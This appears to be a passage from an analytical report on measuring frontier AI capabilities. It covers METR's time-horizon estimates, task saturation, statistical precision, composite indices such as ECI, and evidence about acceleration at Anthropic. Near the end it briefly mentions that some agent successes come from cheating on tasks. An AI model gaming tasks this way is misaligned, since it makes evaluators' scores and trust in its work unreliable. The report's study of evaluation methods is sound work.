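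## Which metrics still separate the strongest models

Tasks that an agent completes about half the time are the most informative about its ability. If an agent almost always succeeds, another success is weak evidence of how much harder a task it could complete. Tasks that it almost always fails are just as uninformative, so a test can also be too hard to separate models.

With METR's logistic curve, an analyst can calculate how much each task contributes. When the horizon is measured in doublings, one task provides:

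information = b² · p(1 − p)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on the task and b is the slope of the curve. The information from independent tasks adds up, and the standard error of the horizon is one divided by the square root of the total. The table uses METR's typical slope of 0.6 and treats it as known. The last column gives the number of independent tasks needed to estimate a horizon to within a factor of two, with 95% confidence.

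| Success rate on the tasks | p(1 − p) | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 43 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 67 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 119 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 225 |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 544 |

Rerunning the same tasks is a poor substitute for adding new ones, because an agent usually passes or fails a given task consistently. Reporting the result in other units doesn't help either, because hours, percentages and index points are equally uncertain when calculated from the same few informative tasks.

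### How Time Horizon 1.1 ran out of hard tasks

By early 2026, METR knew it was running short of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less. For version 1.1 of the suite, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

The extra tasks narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 110 to 1,268 minutes (3.5 doublings) on the old suite to 170 to 729 minutes (2.1 doublings) on the new one. But the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added on 20 February, runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings. At the suite's doubling time of 131 days, that range is equivalent to about 16 months of progress.

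*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an essay from April 2026, shows why precision has fallen. Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes, and 94% on tasks that take 16 minutes to about an hour. The essay estimates that those 82 short tasks add roughly no information. That estimate is slightly too low, since by the formula they provide as much information as about six tasks at 50% success, but they make up more than a third of the suite.

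Most of the remaining evidence had to come from the long tasks. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks that were estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and another ten only some of the time. Ten tasks at 50% success would determine a horizon only to within a factor of about four in either direction, so the wide interval is expected.

With so few informative tasks, the details of how the curve is fitted matter more. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values in the fitted curve. The penalty has little effect when the data clearly show where success drops to 50%, but it can move the horizon a good deal when a model succeeds at nearly every task.

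On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon page and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In August, the page still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Saturation may be only part of the reason, since an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and METR also cites limited capacity and its policy of publishing only estimates it is confident in.

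In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR wanted a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities, which requires tasks that the model can't do. METR (2026) reports that it failed to find such a bound. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved.

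METR therefore had to rely on other evidence. Mythos 5 sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR also thought the advance was roughly on trend, partly because of a little additional evidence from Anthropic. The 38 tasks could still show that Mythos 5 was better than its predecessor, but they couldn't measure the size of the improvement.

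### When intervals overlap

Two models can differ clearly even when their confidence intervals overlap. The *Bigger boat* essay criticizes METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because they overlap substantially, although Sonnet was obviously more capable. LawrenceC, a METR employee, replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and that differences between models are generally significant. Both models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises both horizons.

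Suppose an older model completes eight of 20 long tasks, and a newer one completes the same eight and six more. Their success rates are 40% and 70%, each with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the intervals overlap. But the newer model does better on all six tasks where the results differ, which would happen only one time in 64 if the models were equally good.

This comparison also becomes unreliable when models complete nearly all the tasks. If the older model completes 18 of the 20 tasks and the newer one completes them all, their results differ on only two tasks. If the models were equally good, both of those differences would favor the newer one a quarter of the time.

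LawrenceC nevertheless accepted the criticism of the absolute figure, describing Opus 4.6's horizon as "beyond the ability of METR to accurately measure" with that suite. The essay also objected that METR's chart cut off the top of the model's interval, which hid how high the true value might be. In METR's January note on the method's limitations, Kwa had warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

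Even a change of testing software can obscure a small difference between models. When METR ran its old tasks on two systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes on one and 164 on the other. This 34% difference was well within the margin of error, but it equals almost two months of progress at the 131-day doubling time.

### The November update

The working-week horizons of recent models come from Time Horizon 2, a suite of longer tasks that METR introduced in its update of 20 November 2026. A 40-hour horizon would have been far beyond what the old suite could measure reliably. The new tasks restored some of METR's ability to measure strong models, although Kinniment and colleagues warn in the update's full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

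The weak point is that most of the human times are estimates, as Faisal notes. Errors that differ from task to task flatten the fitted curve, which reduces precision somewhat. An error shared by all tasks moves all the horizons together, so it doesn't change the order of the models.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots with every time horizon, especially as task suites grow to include longer tasks. Their paper provides plots for checking whether the time a task takes humans is still a valid measure of its difficulty.

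Models released close together are hard to separate, even with a good suite of long tasks. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model one month ahead should have a horizon 21% longer. Measuring a single horizon that precisely would take about 550 tasks at 50% success, more than twice as many as Time Horizon 1.1 contains. Comparing the models task by task would take fewer, but the time horizon is still much better for showing progress over several years than for distinguishing between the current leading models.

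The update also contains an index called MCI. An index can measure ability without using human completion times, as Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores do, which avoids errors in estimating those times. To separate the strongest models, it still needs tasks that they sometimes fail.

### How far apart the leaders are on other metrics

Other metrics stop separating models at different levels of ability. The next table shows the gap between the two highest results on several leaderboards described earlier, measured in standard errors. A gap of about two standard errors or more is unlikely to be due to chance. The calculation treats published margins as 95% intervals and the two models' results as independent. Assuming independence probably understates the separation on benchmarks where both models attempt the same tasks.

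| Metric | Highest result | Next result | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Claude Fable 5.2: 41.3% | Claude Opus 5.5: 21.3% | 4.8 |
| APEX-Agents | Gemini 4 Argon: 82.4% | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 75.5% | 2.1 |
| AA-Briefcase | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 1811 | Claude Opus 5.5: 1796 | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra: 57.9% | Claude Fable 5: 44.5% | 1.6 |
| GDPval, against human experts | GPT-5.5: 84.9% | GPT-5.4: 83.0% | 0.5 |
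| GDPval-AA | Claude Opus 5.5: 1866 | Muse Wonder Full: 1857 | 0.5 |

The Remote Labor Index separates its leader from the other models most clearly. It has 240 projects, and Fable 5.2's automation rate is close to 50%, the rate at which each project provides the most information. A year earlier the index was nearly useless for comparing models because the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects, which by the formula is as uninformative as completing 97.5%.

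The index still can't separate every pair of strong models. Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, a difference of one accepted project (51 versus 50). The index may also stop being useful soon, since the best rate can double only once more. Profit has no maximum, but it ranks agents poorly while they all lose money.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has scores in the most informative range but only 66 tasks, so the gap of 13 percentage points between its two highest scores is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-6 Astra is one problem short of a perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4, which leaves that benchmark almost no room to distinguish a stronger model.

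GDPval's comparison with human experts has little room left to separate the strongest models, partly because graders often disagree. Harder tasks leave more room for scores to rise, as on GDPx, where the best score was 12%. But scores also separate models poorly if almost every model fails.

Pairwise ratings compare models with each other, so a leading model always has a close match in another leading model. The judges' ability to see a difference and the number of tasks limit how well these ratings can separate models. On AA-Briefcase, the gap between the top two models is just large enough to be credible.

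A composite index has no maximum, but its precision falls as scores on the benchmarks it combines approach 100%. A one-point rise in capability raises the expected score on a benchmark by that benchmark's slope times p(1 − p), where p is now the expected score.

The table uses a slope of 0.1. Its last column is a plausible deviation of real scores from the curve, divided by the change in score per ECI point.

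| Expected score | Typical deviation | Score change per ECI point | Uncertainty in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 2.5 points | 4 ECI points |
| 90% | 6 points | 0.9 points | 7 ECI points |
| 99% | 2 points | 0.1 points | 20 ECI points |

If the deviations are independent, ten benchmarks with scores around 50% reduce the uncertainty to 1.3 ECI points, while ten with scores around 99% leave it at 6.4. With the second set, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about nine points. Claude Fable 5.2's record rating of 174 was eight points above Fable 5.1's, so an index built only on nearly saturated benchmarks could not have distinguished them reliably.

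Epoch AI can add a hard benchmark without discarding the old series. METR could not add hard tasks as easily while it had to time people on every new one. METR has used Anthropic's index to measure Anthropic's progress, which supports the case for using composite indices to measure the strongest models.

Even that index gives only a rough estimate of how fast models are improving. An index can place a new model clearly above an old one long before it can establish how much progress has accelerated. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's interval for the recent pace as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

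### The cost of longer tasks

The *Bigger boat* essay asked why METR didn't buy more long tasks. The cost rises quickly with task length. By a rough calculation, 43 tasks of 40 hours each, with four human attempts per task, would take 6,880 hours of work and cost $344,000 to $688,000 at the $50–100 an hour that METR paid its original contractors. The same number of month-long tasks, at 167 hours each, would cost $1.4 million to $2.9 million. At the current pace, horizons would grow from a week to a month in about seven months.

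LawrenceC replied that, besides funding, each task needs someone to design it, check the scoring and find people who can finish it. Another commenter estimated that the incomplete set of human times in METR's two main task collections took several researcher-years to produce, and expected the difficulty of building such tasks to grow exponentially. A third pointed out that fewer people can complete the longest tasks, so the human times for them come from a more select group.

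Models may also improve faster than researchers can build a test. METR worked with Epoch AI on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents reimplement existing software. In April, Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job it believes would take an engineer weeks. But LawrenceC said models seemed to have partly saturated MirrorCode while it was still in development, and that it was less representative of the work in METR's existing suite.

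That combination makes sense if agents are unusually good at long tasks with precise specifications. Cotra made a similar distinction in March, estimating that agents already had horizons above 100 hours on extremely well-specified software work, such as writing a compiler. Cotra expected them to pass 100 hours on METR's less precisely specified tasks by the end of the year. In November METR's estimate was still about a working week, though it came from a different task suite.

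Very long tasks may also be divisible into shorter ones. Cotra argues that a person has to debug one failing test alone, but that several people can divide up a month-long software project, with one building the checkout page and another the inventory panel. Many such projects seem to Cotra to be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If agents could divide projects as well as people do, an agent that reliably did 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

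One of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. Suppose two jobs each take one person 160 hours, but a team could finish one in three days and the other in three weeks. The second would count as much harder if measured by team time, whereas the two are equal on METR's current measure. But timing teams would cost even more than timing individuals, so most team times would probably have to be estimates.

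### Measuring without timing everyone

AI judges could estimate how long tasks take humans. Researchers would calibrate a judge on tasks with measured human times, then use it on tasks nobody has timed. This would make long suites much cheaper. A commenter on the *Bigger boat* essay listed this approach among METR's active areas of research.

The calibration would be least reliable for very long tasks, where METR needs it most. A judge that is accurate on tasks of up to eight hours could still be consistently wrong about tasks of 200 hours, and averaging over many tasks would not remove that error. A judge also only labels tasks, so someone still has to build tasks that strong models sometimes fail and find a reliable way to score them.

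With observational data, researchers don't need to invent tasks, because users bring their own. METR's February report mentions that METR has explored estimating time savings through automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. OpenAI and Google have gone further and published data on how well their models handle employees' real work. Faisal cites Naam's figures for the resulting horizons at 80% success, which are about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google, short enough to leave models plenty of room to improve.

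People choose different work for different models, which biases comparisons of their success rates. Suppose employees give an old model one-hour jobs and a newer model four-hour jobs, and each succeeds half the time. The raw success rates are identical even though the newer model is much more capable. Fitting a time horizon corrects for the length of the jobs, but not for employees also giving the newer model vaguer or more difficult jobs of the same length. Randomly assigning models to jobs would remove that bias, but people would sometimes get a worse model than they wanted.

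METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run as fast as possible. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

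This design doesn't need tasks that take a person weeks, and it has no pass mark. A faster script counts as better, so the result can separate two models that would both pass an ordinary test. It could still saturate if both groups approached the fastest possible script. The 1.8 figure compares people using one model with people using another, so it doesn't measure what Fable 5 can do alone or how using it compares with working without AI.

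A single optimisation task can't show whether the same advantage holds in other research. But the method could still produce useful comparisons after time horizons become too long to measure. The commenter who described the cost of METR's human times thought METR might be able to tell in 2027 whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether an agent's horizon exceeds 200 hours.

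## Whether composite indices and time horizons show the same trend

On an ordinary chart, METR's time horizons curve sharply upwards while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises in something close to a straight line. The two can still describe the same progress. If every doubling of the horizon takes the same number of ECI points, a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of five points went roughly with one doubling. For two models A and B, this gives:

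horizon of B = horizon of A · 2^((ECI of B − ECI of A) / 5)

GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which converts to four doublings of the time horizon, or a 16-fold increase. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, so the conversion gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a horizon of about nine minutes.

Three models that fall between them on the index allow a closer check. The table starts from GPT-5's horizon and works downwards. The ECI values come from Epoch AI. METR's horizons for Grok 4 and o3 are as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and its horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from its original paper (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al., 2025).

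| Model | ECI | Horizon predicted from GPT-5 | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 44 minutes | about 50 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 146.9 | 1 hour 29 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| o3 | 147.1 | 1 hour 31 minutes | 1 hour 32 minutes |

The largest error is for Grok 4, whose horizon was 23% longer than predicted. The conversion describes past data well, but all these models came out before Epoch AI published it, so the table doesn't show whether it can predict the horizons of new models.

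Newer models are a harder test of the conversion. On METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, GPT-5's horizon is about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 has almost the same ECI, but its horizon is about five hours, roughly 40% longer. Claude Opus 4.6 has an ECI of 155, five points higher. The conversion predicts that its horizon is ten hours if we start from Opus 4.5, and seven hours if we start from GPT-5.

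Both predictions fall inside the interval around METR's estimate of about 12 hours, but the interval is so wide that almost any prediction would. It spans the equivalent of 18 ECI points, nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

GPT-6 Astra scores 166, 11 points above Opus 4.6. The conversion gives Astra a time horizon of about 55 hours when starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, and about 32 hours when starting from GPT-5. METR's November estimate of roughly a working week lies between the two. That is a good result for a rule of thumb from 2025, although METR measured Astra on a different suite.

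### Forecasting a horizon before METR measured it

In February 2026, before METR had published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, a forecaster tried to predict it from benchmark scores. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to Epoch AI's data, including ARC-AGI-2 and SWE-bench Pro, and refitted the index on ten benchmarks of agentic work or difficult reasoning. The forecaster then regressed the logarithm of METR's horizon on the new capability scores, using eight models from 2025 and giving the more capable ones more weight.

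The regression line fitted Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 very well. It also gave GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model that METR had not yet measured, a horizon close to the 8.7 hours that the forecaster's Twitter followers expected. For Opus 4.6, it gave a horizon far above the 7.9 hours that the followers expected.

Most of that difference came from Opus 4.6's extremely high score on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark for which Codex had no score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the only benchmark with scores for both models, Codex was slightly ahead, by 65% to 63%. The forecaster suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had each published the results that suited them, and settled on guesses of 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for Codex.

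Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many benchmarks. Its results made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-bench Pro look harder. When the forecaster refitted the index, Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither model had any new results. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead with a predicted time horizon of 11 hours.

METR's figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was 38% above the forecaster's personal guess. The regression had correctly predicted that Opus would beat people's expectations, though METR's interval also contains their guesses. A new model with only three or four published scores has an unstable position on any index, and an error of five points in that position doubles or halves the predicted horizon.

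### Estimating human times from the models' results

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) connected the two kinds of metric at the level of individual tasks, using item response theory with a separate difficulty and slope for each task. The data combined METR's original 170 tasks with four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, GDPval, the machine learning competitions in MLE-bench and the security challenges in Cybench. Results were available for about half of the possible pairs of model and task.

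The fit did not use human times. Liu and colleagues then took METR's times and compared them with the difficulties:

log(human time) = slope · difficulty + intercept

The line explained 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by 2.26, so a model's horizon doubles whenever its ability rises by 0.85 units.

This line gives an estimate of how long a person would take on a task that nobody has timed, provided that enough models have tried it. On Cybench, 92.3% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the known human times. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which estimated the times from the task descriptions, consistently guessed too high. But Liu and colleagues left out every Cybench task that no model had solved, because the difficulty of such tasks can't be estimated reliably. The method is therefore weakest on the very long tasks for which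 METR most needs a cheap substitute for timing people.

By this method, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven. The estimates of horizon length differed more. Liu and colleagues put the best model of the time at roughly two hours, while METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five.

Liu and colleagues call their result independent validation of METR's trend, but it is only partly independent. They estimated task difficulties from the models' results but used METR's human times to set the scale, so any systematic error in those times would carry over. The study does support METR's assumption that tasks generally get harder for AI as they get longer for people. However, a straight line can hide detail in this relationship, such as the nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian later found.

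The study also shows that two indices can show the same trend but rank different models first. Epoch AI's method ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, whereas BRIDGE put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead, as METR's time horizons did in January 2026. Liu and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the choice of benchmarks.

### When each series sped up

Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon to October 2024. It reports that the leading models' ECI scores rose by about eight points a year before the acceleration and about 15 points a year after it, but warns that ECI estimates for models before 2023 are very uncertain.

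The conversion turns these rates into doubling times. The last column shows the figures that *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave for METR's horizons.

| ECI period | ECI points per year | Implied doubling time | Doubling time of METR's horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | about 8 | 7.5 months | about 7 months (long-run average) |
| After April 2024 | about 15 | 4 months | about 6 months in 2024, 4.4 months in 2025 |

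The two series agree closely, but they did not speed up by the same percentage, as they should have if five points always corresponded to one doubling. The flat stretch in Nguyen and Fithian's curve may explain part of the difference. Models were crossing it in 2023 and 2024, which made the early growth in horizons look faster and the later acceleration look smaller.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the acceleration more formally on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics questions, and WeirdML, the set of unusual machine learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, to the early part of each series. It then checked how well each curve predicted the results of models released over the next six months, and repeated the test as it added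 more data.

On the first three measures, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the data show a speed-up but don't establish its exact form.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, a setting that companies have not trained for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and companies can train models heavily on such tasks. Work that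 is harder to check may have improved more steadily.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evidence for a second acceleration, beginning in late 2025, comes mainly from a composite index. For its November 2026 assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that these staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

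METR's overall estimate of a twofold speed-up, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible, applies to well-specified tasks. The published measurement behind it is Anthropic's index, AECI, and the result depends on how one analyses it:

| Analysis of AECI | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
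| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

An estimate of acceleration also depends on where the analyst splits the trend line in two. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the trends that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April. With the split at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a speed-up of 1.86 times. Moving the split one model later, to Opus 4.6, raised the speed-up to 4.28 times, because the second line then covered an eight-point jump in two months.

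Such a jump could be a single event. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are consistent with one step up at Mythos and no other change in pace. Unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, and adding the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that it also fits a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, which is still an acceleration, but a smaller one.

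Outsiders cannot check most of METR's other reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even with full access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

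The redactions also cover the cause of the current acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it, but Cotra, who has not seen the unredacted report, notes that METR's reasons for this guess are not public.

METR's time horizons do not clearly show the same second acceleration. If the conversion from index points to doublings still held, progress at 1.9 times the earlier pace would shorten the doubling time from 4.3 months to about 2.3. The latest horizons double about every 3.6 months, only 1.2 times the earlier pace. Part of the gap arises because the horizons cover public models from several companies, for which 1.4 is a fairer comparison than 1.9. Fitting a trend over a longer period would also dilute a recent change. The results are therefore compatible, but the twofold figure comes only from Anthropic's index.

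### The objection that both scales are distorted

Lewis applies the objection about unequal steps on the ECI to every chart of AI progress. The ECI depends on the assumption that scores on all benchmarks follow S-shaped curves that differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores can be used to rank the models but not to measure the distances between them.

Hours are a real unit, but Lewis doubts that they measure ability either. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6's is about seven hours longer. If hours measured ability, that one version update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress before it. Taking logarithms avoids this absurd result and produces a chart that looks much like the ECI's, but the analyst has then chosen the scale partly because it gives a sensible picture.

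Lewis thinks the growth may also look exponential because it is measured in human hours. A slightly harder problem often takes a person several times as long, so a steady improvement in AI would look exponential on this measure.

The objection to treating the two series as confirming each other is that the index may have started giving more weight to whatever was improving fastest. In 2024, benchmark builders released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the same skills that companies were training into their models. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since then have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones.

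This could create an apparent acceleration. Suppose models steadily gain ten points a year in reasoning and two points a year in everything else. An index that weights the two equally rises by six points a year. If new benchmarks shift the weights to 80% reasoning and 20% everything else, the index rises by 8.4 points a year. That is 40% faster, even though the models are still improving at the same rate in each area.

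METR's suite could have a similar switch between kinds of test. Its easiest quarter is mainly short SWAA tasks, and most of the rest are longer HCAST tasks, on which small gains in reliability add up. Lewis finds that the models' scores on the suite started rising faster at about 25%, roughly where they ran out of SWAA tasks to solve. If so, both series might have sped up in 2024 because both switched to tests that separate models more sharply.

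The two series may also agree because they measure similar tasks. METR's results correlate well with Anthropic's index, and *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests this would make sense if the index relies heavily on agentic coding.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders can accept that the units are partly a convention and still use the charts to forecast. A forecaster needs the relationship between the index and the horizon to stay stable, and the rule of five points per doubling has held fairly well as horizons grew from under an hour to a working week. However, if both scales are distorted in the same way, they would agree and still misrepresent the pace of progress.

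The evidence against a shared distortion comes from analyses that avoid the join between easy and hard tests. METR repeated its original analysis without the SWAA tasks and found that the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019 to 2025. The join is therefore unlikely to explain a 40% acceleration, although the comparison used different periods as well as different tasks. BRIDGE gives every task its own slope, so it does not have to fit equally steep curves to SWAA and HCAST tasks, and it still finds exponential growth.

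Epoch AI's mathematics index is also useful evidence because it covers only one subject and still shows acceleration. Lewis replies that its only component from before 2024 has lower discrimination than the newer ones, so the same problem could arise on a smaller scale. WeirdML is a single benchmark, not several joined together, and it shows no acceleration. Lewis's theory predicts that result, but so does Epoch AI's explanation that companies have not trained for WeirdML's unusual rules.

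A one-time change of tests in 2024 cannot explain Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025. Anthropic could have added steeper benchmarks again, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing what is in the index. The 2024 speed-up is probably real, because it appears in several analyses with different weaknesses. Its size is much less certain, and a precise figure such as 90% deserves little confidence.

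### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Comparing developers who reached the same level of ability at different times can help to separate the two explanations. A distortion in the tests should appear at a particular level of ability, whatever the date, while a real change in training should appear at a particular date or when a developer adopts the new method.

In a rough comparison using Epoch AI's table of ECI values, the leading models without reasoning gained about three points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. They then gained about 11 points a year until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. This faster progress came as they passed 130 points, which is consistent with a distortion in the index at that level. But it could also have come from better training methods used across all kinds of models in 2024.

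Progress on Meta's Llama models slowed instead. They gained about 15 points a year from July 2023 to July 2024, when they reached 129, but only about six a year from then until Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. If the index were distorted at 130 points, their gains should have sped up too. Neither comparison is decisive, because there are so few models and the intervals are so wide, but the same analysis across many developers could be.

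Researchers could also run old and new models on the same set of tasks, ranging from very easy to very hard, with a similar mix of skills at each level. If the acceleration disappeared, the changing mix of benchmarks would be its likely cause. Refitting the ECI on only the benchmarks from before 2024, and then on only the later ones, would take less work, but few of the older benchmarks can still distinguish between today's models.

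Neither test would show whether equal steps on the index are equal in any practical sense. To find out, researchers need an outcome with its own unit, such as the time people take to reach a given research result. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, which differed by a factor of 1.8 in METR's November pilot, are 7.5 ECI points apart. Repeating the experiment on several research tasks, with other pairs of models 7.5 points apart, would show whether that gap corresponds to a similar speed-up at every level of the index. If the speed-ups varied widely with no pattern, Lewis would be right that we can learn little from distances on the index about how much better a model is.

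## How reliability, cost and cheating change the scores

A time horizon or an index score doesn't show how often an agent fails on easier work, what each attempt costs or how many of its successes came from cheating. METR publishes an 80% horizon next to the 50% one to give some idea of reliability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both, with METR's corrections, for the newest models that had them in October 2026. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, as in Ord's half-life model, its 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon.

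| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 | 114 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 | 110 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 | 124 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 | 232 minutes |
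| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 186 minutes | 5.6 | 336 minutes |

All six 80% horizons are shorter than they would be if the failure rate were constant. The intervals are wide, and only Opus 4.6's result is clearly shorter by itself, since its 80% interval ends at 170 minutes.

METR's curve also exaggerates the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, because errors in the human times tend to raise the 50% horizon of the strongest models and lower their 80% horizon. METR tried to correct for these errors in Opus 4.6's results, using four different curves on the full suite and on the private tasks alone. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon fell from about ten to between 4.4 and 6.0. The correction is very uncertain, but all eight results are well above 3.1, the ratio expected if the chance of failure stayed constant throughout a task. So either failures become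 less likely as a task goes on, or tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

The choice of success rate changes which model looks better. Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. Mythos Preview also looks like a larger advance over Opus 4.6 at the 80% success rate, where its horizon is 2.7 times as long, than at 50%, where it is 1.5 times as long.

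These comparisons depend on how METR fits the curve. Before the March correction, a penalty made every curve slightly too flat, which lowered the 80% horizons and put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours instead of 12. According to METR, other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls a 50% success rate a low bar and says that METR's suite can still measure progress at 80%. Mythos Preview's results support the point about measurement, since the interval for its 80% horizon spans 2.1 doublings and the interval for its 50% horizon spans 2.7. The second interval is wider because few of the suite's 228 tasks are long enough to test the 50% horizon, and only five take people 16 hours or more.

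However, the low bar matters less for forecasts, because METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates. If Mythos Preview's ratio of 5.6 between the two is typical, the 80% horizon is 2.5 doublings behind. At the suite's doubling time of 131 days, agents should reach today's 50% horizon with 80% reliability in nearly 11 months.

### Why a 99% horizon is hard to measure

Marcus also wants data at 95% and 99% reliability. METR replies that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that the result would be sensitive to broken tasks and the method of analysis.

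An agent would have to succeed on 299 independent tasks in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that its success rate is at least 99%. METR's suite has fewer tasks than that. One broken task in 100 would also make an otherwise perfect agent look 99% reliable. METR cites research suggesting that people fail at one in 100 to 200 trivial tasks, so human error also makes such tasks difficult to time accurately.

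Extrapolating from the 50% and 80% horizons can't replace the missing data at higher reliability, because the estimate depends on the model used. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 implies a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, while the half-life model, starting from the same 12-hour horizon at 50%, implies ten minutes.

### When 50% is enough

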